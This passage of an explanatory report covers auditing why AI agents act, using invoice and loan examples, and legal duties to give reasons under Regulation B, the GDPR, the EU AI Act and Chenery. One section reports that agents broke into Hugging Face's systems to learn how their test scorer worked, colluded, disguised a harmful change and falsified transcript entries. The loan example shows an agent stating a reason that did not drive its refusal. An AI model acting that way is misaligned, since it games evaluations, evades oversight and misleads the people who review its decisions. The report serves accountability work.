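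A company that runs its own model and stores the random draws could go further by repeating the original run with the same draws but without the word. The result could still depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, and few companies store the draws.

The auditor can therefore report that the word "urgent" raised the payment rate from about 30% to 85% in tests, and that this payment probably depended on it. The auditor shouldn't write that the agent paid "because the invoice was urgent" as though the test had proved it. The payment may also have depended on the goods receipt, perhaps with a higher probability than the 0.65 or more for "urgent". These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because an action can depend on several things at once.

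### Inspecting the model's internals

Interpretability researchers use attribution methods to score how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. Chaduvula and colleagues found that two such methods gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. On logs of agents' runs, the methods could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success overall, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run.

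Other methods look for a concept in the model's internal activity. For INV-2291, an engineer could train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect whether that activity encodes the call-back requirement. If the probe detected the requirement just before the payment call, the auditor would have some evidence that the model had processed that part of PAY-4, even if the stated reason never mentioned it. But a model can encode a fact without using it, and Chaduvula and colleagues note that concept-based methods usually reveal correlations rather than causes.

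Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a model cause a behaviour. In a common kind of experiment, the engineer would record the model's activity on the email without "urgent", copy one part of that activity into a run on the email with the word, and see how often the model still pays. If it paid less often, that part of the model would carry some of the word's effect. This resembles the test with the edited email but could also show how the word leads to the payment.

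Such experiments have had mixed results. Li and colleagues found modest evidence of an internal cause in one study but no compact mechanism in the other. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that these methods mostly explain one step of a model's computation, whereas an agent may call its model a dozen times before it makes a payment. The engineer also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model doesn't normally have. For now, interpretability can probably provide evidence for or against a cause that other tests have identified, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it as the main evidence about a payment.

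### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.

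They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring of their test worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion doesn't depend only on the agents' stated reasons. Many agents were already confident that nobody could solve their tasks in the intended way, and the group had found another way to produce the answers, so stealing them would have helped little. The agents also believed that the scorer would read the transcripts of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. This belief was false, but it can still help explain why they acted as they did.

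The messages, reasoning and actions of hundreds of agents agree, which makes this much better evidence of motive than one agent's confession. However, the researchers couldn't test their explanation on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. For example, they couldn't tell the model that nobody would read the transcripts and rerun it to see whether it still joined the attack.

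Wijk and colleagues also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. These AI analysts made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an incident without making clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a harmful change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as about 5% of the agents ran on it, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. Some transcripts were incomplete or contained falsified entries, though the researchers found only small-scale falsification. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

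Knowing what the agents were trying to achieve does not explain why the model tended to behave this way. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the inquiry did not cover this question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months. A company that rents its model could not investigate INV-2291 this way, because it has no access to the developer's training records.

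## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

The reason an agent acted matters most when the law entitles someone to know it. The company has no legal duty to explain its decision on invoice INV-2291, because it paid the invoice and turned nobody down. A lender, employer or public agency that uses an agent to refuse people may owe them an explanation. The rules differ on whether that explanation must identify what actually led to the refusal.

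### Records and reasons

A duty to give reasons serves the person affected by a decision. That person usually sees only a letter, not the records that must be kept for whoever checks the decision later, such as an auditor or regulator.

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, a lender need not send a notice if the applicant withdraws the application, but it must still keep the records.

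Neither duty replaces the other. Under the commentary, a lender that refuses an applicant because of unpaid debts in a credit report must mention those debts in the notice. Saying that it used a credit report is not enough. A clear letter to the applicant also does not replace the logs that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

### A loan refused for a true reason

In an invented case, Novak applies for a loan of €12,000. She earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,380 of it, or 46%, on existing debts. The lender's policy, LN-2, requires a refusal if debt payments exceed 40% of income. The lender's agent reads her file and refuses the loan without human involvement, giving the reason "debt payments exceed 40% of income". The reason is true, and under LN-2 it is enough to justify the refusal.

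The lender later changes parts of the file and reruns the decision, as an auditor of INV-2291 might do by changing the word "urgent". The file also shows that Novak was out of work for seven months four years ago, which LN-2 doesn't mention.

| File given to the agent | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Novak's real file | 95 |
| Debt payments cut to 30% of income, employment gap left in | 93 |
| Employment gap removed, debt payments left at 46% | 8 |

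Suppose these tests show for certain that the employment gap led to the refusal and that the debts made no difference. Real tests would leave some doubt about a single decision.

A correct application of LN-2 would also have led to a refusal, but the letter still gives Novak bad advice. If she pays off debts until they take 30% of her income and applies again, the agent will almost certainly refuse her again. The tests also suggest that applicants with equally high debts and no employment gap usually get their loans, which she can't learn from the letter.

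### The factors actually considered

The commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. In Novak's case, "employment history" would probably have been enough.

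The commentary gives more detailed instructions for two kinds of decision. In a credit scoring system, each factor earns points, and the lender must name the factors that lowered the applicant's score most, even if their relevance is unclear to the applicant, as with the age of the applicant's car. In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to the factors in the record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. An agent fits neither system very well, because it doesn't award points and isn't a person.

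The lender's best defence is weak. It relies on the wording for judgmental systems, on the grounds that the agent read the debt figures and so in a sense reviewed them. But the lender must also disclose the principal reasons, and the letter leaves out the only factor that made a difference. An appendix to the regulation supports this reading, because under it a lender that uses the sample form does not comply by ticking the nearest listed reason if that was not the factor it used.

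In its 2022 circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is not a defence. A 2023 circular covered the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

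According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but directed the Bureau not to enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the duty they interpreted, which comes from the Act and the regulation. However, the Bureau may well pursue fewer cases like Novak's as a result.

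A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed Regulation B, but the notice of reasons is not among the main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). One listed change removes all references to discrimination by effect, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. If Novak's gap was parental leave, that change could make the agent's practice harder to challenge under Regulation B. An accurate notice would then be more useful to her, because she might not otherwise learn that the gap counted.

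### The procedure actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many kinds of decisions about people besides credit decisions. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

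The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a telephone contract. A mobile operator refused a customer a contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. But according to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested very good credit. The explanation therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

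The Court held that the person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet used, even if the system is complex. If the actual profiling result differed from the one the company had told her about, the company had to explain the difference.

The Court also ruled that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So the lender could not satisfy Novak's request by sending her the agent's complete audit trail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The lender's reruns would give Novak this kind of information, showing her that her employment gap mattered and her debts did not.

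Checking whether an explanation is true is harder for the person affected. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could test the company's account. The Court of Justice did not give her direct access to such data. If a company objects because the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see. Novak would probably need a regulator's help to discover that her letter was wrong.

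The word "solely" limits these rights. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* connects the ruling with the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, under which a credit score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 when an employee approves whatever the agent recommends. Whether Article 22 applies is less certain if the employee reads the file and reaches an independent view.

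### Article 86 of the AI Act

TechTarget describes recruiters who make the final decision themselves but work from software's scores and summaries of interviews, so the software determines what they see. Article 86 of the EU AI Act could cover such a case even if Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Article 86 applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

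The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be used for one of the high-risk purposes in Annex III, such as credit, recruitment or public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give this right.

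Because of that last condition, some lawyers doubt that Article 86 adds much. A comment published by AlgoSoc concedes that Article 86 adds little if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. The Court has since confirmed the GDPR right, so Article 86 probably matters most for decisions in which a person played a meaningful part.

The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act, and the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows no amendment to the article. But an amendment to the Act that month postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. A lender might argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before then, but it would be unwise to count on that argument succeeding.

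The article also leaves open what counts as a main element, and it doesn't contain the word "actually", which was so important in the other two texts. A lender could say that the main element of Novak's refusal was her debts, since they justify it under LN-2. She could answer that a fact which made no difference to the decision is not an element of it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That purpose supports Novak's reading, because she can't challenge the use of her employment gap when nobody has told her it was used.

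### The grounds given at the time

US administrative law has a different standard. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned managers of a utility holding company who bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan on condition that the managers give up those shares at cost plus interest, although other holders could convert theirs into new stock. It based this condition on principles that courts had developed for trustees.

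The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order on another ground, the Commission's long experience of reorganisations. The Court accepted that such experience might have supported an order, but it had to measure this one "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and the Commission had not relied on that experience.

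Justice Black, dissenting with two others, thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and complained that the Court was sending the case back for a change of wording. Later events partly supported his view. The U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, the 1947 sequel, records that the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Commission won. Still, the Commission itself, not its lawyers, had to make the judgement and answer for it.

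The rule binds federal agencies, so it would apply to an agency that used an AI agent to refuse a benefit. It is only an analogy for a private lender. Congress had entrusted the judgement to the Commission, so a court that supplied a better ground would have been exercising the Commission's power. A court reviewing a loan refusal takes no such power from the lender. The rule is unusual even within government. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, and appeal courts can affirm a lower court's decision even if its reasons were wrong.

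A company could still adopt the rule voluntarily. The rule would stop the lender from answering Novak's complaint with a reason, such as her low savings, that nobody mentioned when the agent refused her.

### How the refusal fares

| Standard | What it requires | Novak's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| LN-2 | Refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income | Met |
| Chenery, as an analogy | A ground stated at the time that supports the decision | Met |
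| Regulation B | The principal reasons, from factors actually considered | Probably failed |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied | Failed if the lender gives only the stated reason when she asks |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Open |

The refusal passes the Chenery test because a court applying that rule normally looks at the grounds in the record. The agent recorded a sufficient ground before the refusal, and nobody changed it. The test rules out reasons invented after a decision, but it can't show whether a reason recorded beforehand was the actual basis for the decision. No court appears to have applied Regulation B or the GDPR to a language model whose stated reason didn't match the basis for its decision, so the verdicts under those two laws are interpretations of their texts.

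### Letting a fixed rule decide

The lender could avoid the mismatch by having ordinary code make the decision instead of the agent. The agent would find Novak's income and debts and link each figure to a document. The code would then compute the ratio, apply LN-2 and write the reason into the letter. That reason would be true because LN-2 would be the code's only basis for a refusal.

This makes the legal duties much easier to meet. The commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the factor that triggered an automatic refusal. For the GDPR, the lender could tell Novak that the loan would have passed if her monthly debt payments had been €180 lower, since 40% of €3,000 is €1,200.

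The agent can still influence the result through the facts it reports. For example, an applicant might have debt payments of €1,140 and an income of €3,000, including €400 from freelance work, which gives a ratio of 38%. If the agent overlooks the freelance income, the ratio becomes 44% and the code refuses the loan. If the agent searched less thoroughly when a file contained an employment gap, the gap would again help cause refusals, but each letter would give the debts as the reason. The lender therefore has to check the extracted facts and let applicants correct them.

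The larger drawback is the loss of judgement. Under a fixed rule, the lender refuses someone at 41% who starts a better-paid job next month. If the rule turns away 200 sound borrowers a year and each loan would have earned €600, it costs the lender €120,000. The lender could refer borderline files to a person or an agent, but under the commentary it must then give reasons for any refusal from both the rule and the later assessment, so the original problem returns for those files. A fixed rule also suits loans and many benefits far better than hiring, because few employers could write down in advance what makes a good interview.

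### Testing the reasons across many cases

The alternative is to let the agent decide and measure how often the reasons it gives affect its decisions. Suppose the lender samples 500 refusals that cite debt. It runs the agent on each file ten times unchanged and ten times with the debts reduced below the limit, and counts the reason as confirmed if the agent refuses much less often with the lower debts. The lender confirms 460 of the 500, or 92%, with a 95% interval of about 90% to 94%. At an assumed 5 cents a run, the 10,000 runs cost €500, plus the staff time to design them.

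That costs the lender little and preserves the agent's flexibility. It would also reveal a pattern like the one in Novak's case if the lender tested employment gaps. But each applicant is entitled to the reasons for her own refusal. If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year because of debt and the test confirms that reason in 92% of cases, about 800 people receive a reason that the test could not confirm. The commentary on Regulation B sets no acceptable error rate.

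The lender could instead test every refusal before sending the letter. With 20 runs of the original file and 20 for each of four possible factors, testing 10,000 refusals would take a million runs and cost about €50,000. Twenty runs per factor would still reveal only large effects, and only for the four factors tested. Explanation methods applied after a decision are also limited because they only approximate the model. In the withdrawn circular of 2022, the CFPB expected lenders to validate the approximation but doubted that this was always possible.

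Regulation B arguably already tolerates approximation in the reasons lenders give. For scoring systems, the CFPB lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average, or by using another method that gives similar results. Lenders can check such a method against the points, which they know exactly. An agent has no points to check against, so the permission doesn't transfer easily.

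For loans, the fixed rule is probably worth its higher cost, with statistical tests used only to check the agent's fact-finding. In hiring, testing may be the only practical choice, and an employer that can't confirm the agent's reasons should have a person assess the candidate from scratch.

The lender still has to resolve Novak's case. It shouldn't keep defending the original refusal by citing her debts, because it now knows they made no difference. It can tell her what happened and reconsider her application under the fixed rule. It would refuse her again, but this time because of her debts, so paying them down would help.
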